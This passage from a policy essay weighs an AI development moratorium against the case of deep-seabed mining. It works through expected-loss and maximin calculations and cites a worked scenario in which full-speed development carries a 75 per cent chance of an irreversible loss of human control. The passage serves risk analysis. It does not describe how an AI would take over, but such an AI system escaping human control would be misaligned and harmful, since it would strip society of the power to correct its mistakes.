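| Work moves to careless developers | 10% | 15% | 20 | 100 | 170 | Proceed |

The moratorium is the better choice when the fall in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by 1,000, exceeds the loss from delay. In the starting case, waiting is justified even if it loses up to 50 units. The case with a small danger and a small loss from delay is closest to deep-seabed mining, where waiting loses so little that even a modest gain in knowledge justifies it.

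Many people would say that 1,000 is far too low a figure for human extinction. At 10,000, the moratorium is also the better choice when the catastrophe is less likely and when delay causes large losses. But it is still the worse choice when nothing is learned during the delay, with an expected loss of 1,020 against 1,000 without it. No figure for the catastrophe can change that, because a government that waits five years and then takes the same gamble has only added the losses from waiting.

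Anyone who thinks we would learn nothing from delay should therefore want either no moratorium or a permanent ban. Suppose that giving up the capability for ever would mean a loss of 200 units. A permanent ban would then be better than proceeding if the chance of catastrophe was above 20 per cent and could never fall. A permanent ban is also the maximin choice, even if the chance of catastrophe is one in a million, because its worst outcome is a loss of 200 rather than 1,000. Maximin does not support a temporary moratorium, because the same risk of losing 1,000 would remain when it ended.

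Knowledge can also help the government decide whether to allow the capability at all. If five years of research would show for certain whether the capability was dangerous, the government could allow it in the nine cases out of ten where it was safe and abandon it in the tenth. The expected loss would be 38 units, lower than for any other choice in the starting case.

The crucial question is therefore how much a year of delay improves safety, and Gan points out that nobody has measured this. His model starts from the AI Futures Project's worked example, in which development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. Under one policy, a laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its normal development schedule. At the lowest research productivity for which this policy can meet both the risk ceiling and the deadline,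 it cuts that chance to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from AI over five years. If safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, seven and a half months of it would be enough, and customers would lose 4.1 per cent. These figures rest on judgements, not data, but they show how large the gain from waiting could be if the research works.

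Bostrom's calculations support the same conclusion. He finds that the longest delays make sense when safety improves slowly but steadily. If it improves very fast, a short wait is enough. If it hardly improves, waiting achieves little, unless the danger is so extreme that nobody should ever launch. He also warns that badly designed pauses could do more harm than good, as in the table's last case.

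### Where AI suits precaution better than mining does

Seabed mining does permanent but limited damage. Governments can allow mining in one field, leave others untouched, and close the mine if the results are terrible. An irreversible loss of control over AI would affect everyone and take away the power to correct the mistake. Delay also leads to deaths, but a society that has waited too long can still notice its error and change the rule.

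Delay is also more likely to produce useful knowledge in AI than in seabed mining. The delay over seabed regulations has slowed the research that mining companies pay for, whereas the rules of an AI pause could require laboratories to move their computing power to safety research.

They could also recover some of the lost time. In Gan's scenario, a laboratory's computing power quadruples every year. After a year's delay, it could repeat its original development schedule with one eighth of its computing power instead of one half, and use the rest to keep working on safety. What researchers learn about controlling one model may protect every later one, whereas a survey of one nodule field mostly describes that field. Gan's results depend heavily on this transfer. If methods that work on today's models fail on much stronger ones, an early pause improves safety much less than he estimates.
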